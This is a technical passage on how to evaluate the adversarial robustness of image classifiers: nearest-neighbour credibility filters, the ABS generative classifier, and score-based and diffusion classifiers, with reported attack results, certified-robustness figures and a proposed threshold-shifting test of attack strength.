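Recalibration can bring the ties back. The obvious choice of calibration images is fresh inner points. In pixel space, all their nearest neighbours are other inner points, so every calibration score is zero. An input then has a p-value of 1 for a class if every neighbour votes for it and 0 otherwise. Whenever two layers disagree, both classes tie at 0. Keeping the original 750 calibration scores avoids this, but they come from a different task, so the p-values would no longer limit how many clean images the filter rejects. The tester could also break ties by the number of votes. The tester should report the chosen option with the results.

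The credibility filter is a detector, so an attack on it has to pass both a regular and an inverted test. Zimmermann and colleagues leave the detector unchanged, but that is impossible here because credibility comes from the same stored examples as the prediction. The number of planted copies directly controls the planted example's credibility. With c copies at each of four layers, the example has 4(75 − c) dissenting votes. The filter accepts it if c is 75 and will probably reject it if c is 60, which gives 60 dissenting votes.

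A tester can run both the regular and the inverted test on one head by planting two examples at different points on the surface of the ball, one with 75 copies and one with 60. The regular test counts only adversarial examples that the filter accepts, and the inverted test only those it rejects. An attack that ignores credibility will usually end up at whichever planted example is easier to reach, so it can't score well on both tests. Using a separate head for each test would be worse, because such an attack could pass both if nearly every image it found was accepted in the head with 75 copies and rejected in the head with 60, as would be likely.

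### How much of the original head remains

The rebuilt head still takes a vote among 75 neighbours, so an attack that runs PGD directly on the vote would fail the test, as it should. The test would also catch an attack that can't follow gradients through the extractor. If the replacement head were linear, the test would miss the problem with running PGD on the vote.

The rebuilt head is simpler than the original near the planted example. Only two locations matter there, one for the planted copies and one for the opposing copies, and the head assigns an input to the nearer one. It therefore behaves like a nearest-prototype head with a flat boundary. A real neighbour head has a boundary made of many flat pieces, and crossing it may require bringing 38 different examples, which lie in different directions, into the set of nearest neighbours.

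This makes the choice of guide samples too easy. For k = 75, the 2020 attack starts with 76 guide samples, half of them from a wrong class. In the rebuilt test those 38 are all the same point, whereas on the real defence they are different images and a poor selection can make the attack fail. Shifting the stored copies by small random amounts would make them distinct, but the shifts have to be much smaller than the gap between the two groups, so at κ = 0.999 they would hardly matter.

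The scale of the distances changes too. For a Euclidean neighbour head, multiplying all the features, including the input's, by one constant is the counterpart of rescaling the logits. This doesn't change which points are neighbours, and it brings the distances back to the range the attack's settings were chosen for. It has no effect on Deep kNN, because cosine distance ignores the length of a vector. An attack on Deep kNN could therefore fail simply because its settings don't suit such short distances.

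A high score would thus show that the attack can optimise through the extractor and handle a vote that has no gradient, but not that it can choose good guide samples. A low score would be harder to interpret than with a linear head, because the changed scale might be the cause. A simple attack that minimises the distance between the input's features and the planted features can help check this. If it succeeds where the attack under test fails, the planted example was within reach.

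The single-layer defence provides a check on the rebuilt test. Sitawarin and Wagner found that their gradient attack had trouble finding adversarial examples for an MNIST network trained adversarially under ℓ∞. A decision-based attack on the same network needed an average ℓ2 change of only about 2.0 on the first hundred test images, much less than the gradient attack. On a neighbour head with features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, the gradient attack did better than the decision-based one. A useful test should therefore give the gradient attack a low score on the first network and a high score on the second.

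## Classifiers that compare generative likelihoods

A tester can replace the stored examples of a neighbour head and leave the feature extractor alone. A generative classifier has no such part to replace, because nearly the whole model takes part in computing each class's score. It contains a model p(x|y) of what images of each class y look like, and it classifies by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

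Here p(y) is the frequency of class y. The denominator p(x) is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the choice. If all classes are equally common, the classifier picks the class with the highest likelihood p(x|y).

The likelihood of a whole image is extremely small, so software works with its logarithm. Suppose a cat photograph has a log-likelihood of −6,600 under the cat model and −6,640 under the dog model. With a difference of 40, the classifier assigns dog a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

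These classifiers rest on the hope that a small change to a cat photograph can't make it a plausible picture of a dog. A generative model has to account for the whole image, while an ordinary network learns only what separates the classes, and nothing controls its outputs on images unlike its training data.

### Analysis by synthesis

Schott and colleagues called their classifier for MNIST digits analysis by synthesis, or ABS. It has one variational autoencoder per digit. This is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers z (the latent vector) and a decoder G that draws an image from z. An attacker could fool the encoder like any other network, so ABS uses it only in training. At test time it searches for the best latent vector directly, and the score of class c is

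ℓ_c(x) = max_z [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ].

The first term measures how well the decoder for class c can redraw the image, and σ is a constant. The penalty discourages unusual latent vectors. For each class, the search tries 8,000 random latent vectors, then improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. With ten digits, one prediction takes 80,000 decoder passes for the random search and 500 gradient steps.

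Apart from the penalty, ABS is a nearest-prototype classifier whose prototypes are all the images that each decoder can generate. This guarantees some robustness under the ℓ2 distance. Suppose an image is at distance a from the closest generated image of the right digit and at distance d from the closest generated image of any wrong digit. A change of size ε can increase the first distance to at most a + ε and reduce the second to no less than d − ε, so the prediction can't change while ε is below (d − a)/2. If a is 2 and d is 5, changes smaller than 1.5 can't alter the prediction.

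Schott and colleagues computed a mean guaranteed distance of 0.690 with the penalty included. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the closest drawing of each wrong digit. If it misses one, d is too large and so is the guaranteed distance. They argue that the search is reliable because the latent space is small and smooth, but they have no proof.

The search also makes exact gradients hard to get, so Schott and colleagues estimated them by changing one pixel at a time. They added attacks that use only the predicted class. They also designed a latent descent attack, which finds the best-fitting wrong class and moves the image 1% of the way towards that class's drawing at each step. The Binary ABS variant first rounds every pixel to black or white. The figures are accuracies in per cent. BIM is essentially PGD, and DeepFool repeatedly steps towards an estimate of the nearest decision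 boundary.

| Attack | Limit | ABS | Binary ABS | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| Transfer from another network | ℓ2, 1.5 | 94 | 86 | 94 |
| Boundary Attack (predicted class only) | ℓ2, 1.5 | 83 | 91 | 37 |
| DeepFool, estimated gradients | ℓ2, 1.5 | 83 | 41 | 90 |
| Latent descent | ℓ2, 1.5 | 85 | 97 | – |
| All ℓ2 attacks together | ℓ2, 1.5 | 80 | 39 | 35 |
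| Transfer from another network | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 73 | 88 | 92 |
| BIM, estimated gradients | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 13 | 86 | 89 |
| All ℓ∞ attacks together | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 8 | 77 | 88 |
| All attacks on the number of changed pixels | 12 pixels | 78 | 82 | 0 |

No model does best in every test. ABS is strong under ℓ2 and weak under ℓ∞, while Binary ABS is the reverse. Rounding probably explains much of Binary ABS's strength under ℓ∞, since an ordinary network with the same rounding kept 64% accuracy under ℓ∞.

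Other attacks were stronger than latent descent, the adaptive attack designed for ABS. Latent descent left Binary ABS at 97% accuracy, while all the ℓ2 attacks together reduced it to 39%. An evaluation that used only latent descent would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

### Differentiating through the search

Schott and colleagues acknowledged that the missing gradients might give ABS an unfair advantage. In *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) found a way to compute them. The best latent vector z\* depends on the image, so the attacker needs to know how z\* changes with each pixel. Their inversion attack first runs the search to find z\*, then takes five steps backwards, away from the optimum, and five steps forwards again. The image appears in the formula for each forward step, so the attack can differentiate through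 those five steps instead of the hundreds in the full search.

They tested the inversion attack on their own two-class ABS models, trained on the digits 3 and 5. With 32 numbers in the latent vector, latent descent fooled the model with an average ℓ2 change of 5.34, and the inversion attack with 3.90. With eight numbers, the averages were 6.16 and 4.85. Latent descent had therefore overestimated the smallest change that fools the model by at least 37% and 27%, respectively. These distances aren't comparable with those of Schott and colleagues, because the pixel values here run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

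The models with longer latent vectors were easier to fool because their decoders were more flexible, so one trained only on threes could also draw a passable five. Even under the new attack, Chen and colleagues judged ABS to be about as robust as adversarial training.

Other designs have more components, which makes it easier to get an attack wrong. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied draws random latent vectors for each class. Its score combines the error in reconstructing the image, a second classification loss and two terms for how probable the latent vector is. They chose this defence partly because its complexity makes it hard to evaluate, and they recommend simple attacks aimed at the most important components.

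### Score-based models on photographs

ABS didn't work well on photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean images correctly. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) tried a much better generative model in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*. A score-based model uses a neural network to guide a smooth, reversible process that turns an image into pure noise. The log-likelihood of the image is the log-probability of the resulting noise, plus a correction for how much the process stretches or squeezes space.

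They first considered training one model per class, as in ABS, but models trained on a tenth of the data each were unstable and overfitted. They instead used a single network with the class label as an extra input. It reached 95.04% accuracy on clean images and needed 3.11 bits per pixel value to encode them, a log-likelihood of about −6,600 for an image of 3,072 values.

PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero on 216 images, both at 8/255 under ℓ∞ and at 0.5 under ℓ2, so no further test is needed to show that it had no measurable robustness at these perturbation sizes. Computing the gradients was slow (about 90 minutes for one forward and backward pass), but Zimmermann and colleagues checked them against numerical estimates.

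Comparing likelihoods is therefore not enough for robustness, even with a good model. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that ABS had benefited from MNIST, where Euclidean distance is a reasonable measure of how different two digits look. Some earlier generative models gave a blend of two photographs a higher likelihood than either original. Zimmermann and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation, because their model did not do this and was still not robust.

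### Diffusion classifiers

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reported the opposite result with a closely related model. A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the noise in a noisy image. To classify an image, the method adds random noise to it at many levels, and the network predicts that noise once for each class label. The negative average squared error for a label approximates the image's log-likelihood given that label, so the classifier picks the label with the smallest error.

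This diffusion classifier was only moderately robust, so they added a step called likelihood maximisation. Before classifying, the defence changes the image by up to 8/255 per pixel value, in five gradient steps, to reduce its prediction error without any class label. The combination is the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). They measured these accuracies, in per cent, on 512 CIFAR-10 images:

| Classifier | Clean images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
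|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 |
| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary network | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 |
| Adversarial training for ℓ∞ | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 |
| Adversarial training for ℓ2 | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 |

RDC's lead over adversarial training under ℓ∞ is about 24 images. Most of its robustness there comes from likelihood maximisation, which does almost as well when placed in front of an ordinary network. Likelihood maximisation is also the step the attacks handled least well.

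Computing an exact gradient through likelihood maximisation requires second derivatives and a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack with an approximate gradient as their main attack. The approximation treats the maximisation as if it left the image unchanged. They compared it with the exact gradient on a version of RDC with one maximisation step instead of five. Robust accuracy was 69.92% with the approximation and 69.53% with the exact gradient, a difference of two images. They concluded that the approximation is good enough, but an error that is small over one step may grow over five.

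They also tried an attack that maximises cross-entropy while looking for images whose prediction error is already low, since likelihood maximisation should hardly alter such images. They ran it with three weights on this second aim, one of them zero, and counted a success if any of the three worked. Accuracy under this attack was 77.54%. With a weight of zero the attack only maximises cross-entropy, so the combination should have been at least as strong as a plain cross-entropy attack. It did worse than the main attack, which suggests that it lacked some of AutoAttack's other losses or searches, and the result adds little evidence of robustness.

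Under an attack that slightly shifts the positions of pixels, the diffusion classifier kept 93.55% accuracy, the same as on clean images. The same attack reduced both adversarially trained networks in the table to about 5% or less. The diffusion classifier's result is worth checking, because the classifier may really be insensitive to such shifts, or the attack may have failed to find shifts that would fool it.

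Chen and colleagues also report, as evidence against gradient masking, that repeated gradients of the diffusion classifier have a cosine similarity of about 98%. This rules out noise as the main obstacle to a gradient-based attack, but consistent gradients can still point in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

Chen and colleagues also argue that accurate density estimates make a classifier robust. They report that an ideal diffusion classifier, defined as the model with the lowest possible error on the training and test images together, reached 100% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This classifier compares an input with stored images, including the clean version of the image under attack, so its perfect score is unsurprising and is weak evidence about the robustness of a trained network.

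The same paper gives a reason for caution about purification, which cleans an image before classifying it. DiffPure, an earlier defence that purifies images with a diffusion model, had a reported robust accuracy of 71.29% against ℓ∞ attacks. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 44.53% by using exact gradients averaged over the defence's randomness.

A successor, *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024), builds its classifier on Stable Diffusion, a large image generator. It reports that, before any extra training, the classifier has 79.52% accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ and 81.18% with ℓ2, both at ε = 0.05. The same ε allows much larger changes under ℓ∞. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball are at an ℓ2 distance of 2.77, about 55 times the ℓ2 limit. Yet accuracy is less than two percentage points lower under the ℓ∞ attack, so that attack may not be using the extra room.

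Diffusion classifiers have so far kept their reputation for adversarial robustness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still lists it among their desirable properties, but notes that the competitive models on RobustBench rely on adversarial training. RDC would not qualify for that leaderboard because it makes random choices and runs an optimisation loop during prediction.

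### What the certificates cover

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size alters the prediction, so it doesn't depend on any attack. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that the probabilities of a diffusion classifier can change only at a limited rate as the image changes, so a small change can't alter the prediction if the leading class is far enough ahead. The average certified ℓ2 distance was 0.156, and this method can't certify more than 0.39.

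They got further with a modified classifier that takes a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, it was certifiably correct on these shares of 512 images:

| ℓ2 distance | Certified accuracy (%) | Largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2 | 1.2/255 |
| 0.5 | 70.7 | 2.3/255 |
| 0.75 | 54.5 | 3.5/255 |
| 1.0 | 38.2 | 4.6/255 |

The last column follows from the geometry of the ℓ∞ ball in 3,072 dimensions. At a radius of 8/255, its corners are at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the center, well beyond the largest distance in the table. These certificates make RDC's 82.03% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 more plausible, although they apply to a different classifier. They give no support to the 75.67% under ℓ∞, whose credibility still depends on how strong the attacks were.

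### Why there is no head to replace

A test of those attacks would help, but Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that adapting the binarization test to generative likelihoods might be "harder or impossible". They gave no reasons, though the designs above suggest three.

One difficulty is that the last stage of these classifiers does very little. ABS computes ten scores using ten decoders and a search, then only rescales them and picks the largest. In a diffusion classifier, the class label enters the network itself. If the tester counts everything before the last stage as the feature extractor, the head is too simple to retrain, but if the tester counts it as part of the head, there is no extractor left to keep.

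Retraining would also mean fitting two new density models around every test image, one to about a thousand inner points and the other to a single planted example. Score-based models were already unstable when each was trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10. A density model fitted to one image can increase that image's likelihood without limit by concentrating its density there, so training has no sensible end point.

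Finally, the test needs a replacement head with perfect accuracy on its training points, and fitting densities doesn't optimize for that. Each model learns to give its own points a high likelihood, even if the other model gives them a higher one. The tester could separate the clean image from the planted example with two very simple densities, such as bell curves of equal width centred on each. But these amount to a nearest-prototype head on raw pixels, which would remove the defence's networks and everything that made it hard to attack.

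### A proposed test that moves only the threshold

One possible substitute leaves all the density models alone. It is a proposal, and the reasoning behind it has no experiment to support it yet. The tester keeps the model of the clean image's class and the model of one other class, and computes the log-likelihood ratio

r(x) = log p(x|dog) − log p(x|cat).

With equally common classes, the original defence prefers dog to cat when r is above 0. The tester replaces 0 with a lower threshold τ, chosen so that one boundary point is above it and every inner point is below. That boundary point is the planted example. If r_in is the highest ratio among the inner points (including the clean image) and r_b is the ratio of the planted example, then

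τ = r_in + κ (r_b − r_in).

This is equivalent to setting a much higher prior probability for dogs than for cats. Chen and colleagues already add log p(y) to each score in RDC to account for unequal class frequencies, so the change uses a mechanism the defence already has.

The table continues the example of the cat photograph. With κ = 0.5 the threshold is −33, and with κ = 0.9 it is −30.6.

| Image | Cat model | Dog model | Ratio r | r − τ, κ = 0.5 | r − τ, κ = 0.9 |
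|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | −6,600 | −6,640 | −40 | −7 | −9.4 |
| Inner point | −6,612 | −6,648 | −36 | −3 | −5.4 |
| Inner point | −6,610 | −6,652 | −42 | −9 | −11.4 |
| First boundary point | −6,631 | −6,669 | −38 | −5 | −7.4 |
| Second boundary point | −6,634 | −6,664 | −30 | 3 | 0.6 |

The tester rejects the first boundary point because an inner point has a higher ratio, and uses the second as the planted example. The tester then runs the original attack, which succeeds if it finds any image in the ε-ball with a ratio above τ.

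Lowering the threshold reduces the clean photograph's margin from 40 to 7, which raises the probability of dog from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.0009. As in the linear test, the tester has to restore the original scale, here by multiplying r − τ by 40/7, which changes no decision. The tester also has to compute every ratio on the defence's final output. In RDC, this means after likelihood maximisation, which may move the planted example back towards the clean image.

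### When the threshold test fails

The linear test chooses new weights to suit the planted example, but here the likelihood ratio is fixed, so the tester has to find a boundary point that already scores higher than every inner point. If there is none, the test is impossible for that image and pair of classes. As a rough guide, suppose the ratio is a linear function of the pixels and there are 1,000 inner points with the usual 5% gap. A random corner of the ball then has about a 4% chance of scoring higher than all of them, so a sample of 100 corners would nearly always include a suitable point.

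But a planted example that is easy to find by chance makes a poor test. Suppose the tester keeps the best of m random corners and sets κ close to 1, and an attack then tries n more random corners. Each of the m + n corners is equally likely to be the best, so the attack succeeds with probability of about n/(m + n). With n = 200, this is 67% for m = 100 and 2% for m = 10,000.

RDC would need a great deal of computation to evaluate that many corners. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purification method, puts RDC's computation at N + T network steps per prediction, where N is the number of likelihood maximisation steps and T is the number of noise levels, typically 1,000. Ten thousand corners would therefore take about ten million steps for one test image.

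A method that takes less computation is to choose the corner by moving every pixel value of the cat photograph by ε towards the corresponding value in a real photograph of a dog. This may raise the ratio far more than a random corner does, and random guessing is unlikely to match it. But an attack such as latent descent moves in a similar way and could find the planted example too easily.

Sampling noise is the other cause of failure. A diffusion classifier estimates each likelihood from random noise, so r varies from one run to the next. If the standard deviation of r is 2 in the example, the planted example falls on the wrong side of the threshold about 7% of the time with κ = 0.5 and 38% of the time with κ = 0.9. Averaging 100 runs would reduce the 38% to about 0.1%, but would take 100 times as much computation. When the noise is larger than the gap between r_in and r_b, no setting of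 κ gives a reliable test.

Using the same noisy images for both classes should help, because much of the error is common to the two models and cancels in the ratio. In their 2024 work on certificates, Chen and colleagues found that sharing the images let them use as few as eight noise levels without losing accuracy. After choosing the planted example, the tester should measure it again with fresh noise, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

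Passing the threshold test shows less than passing the linear one. In the example, an attack has to raise the ratio from −40 to about −30 to pass the test, but it would have to raise it to 0 to fool the real defence. An attack that makes early progress and then stalls at −25 would pass. Like the two-centre test for prototype heads, the threshold test also doesn't check how the attack chooses among nine wrong classes.
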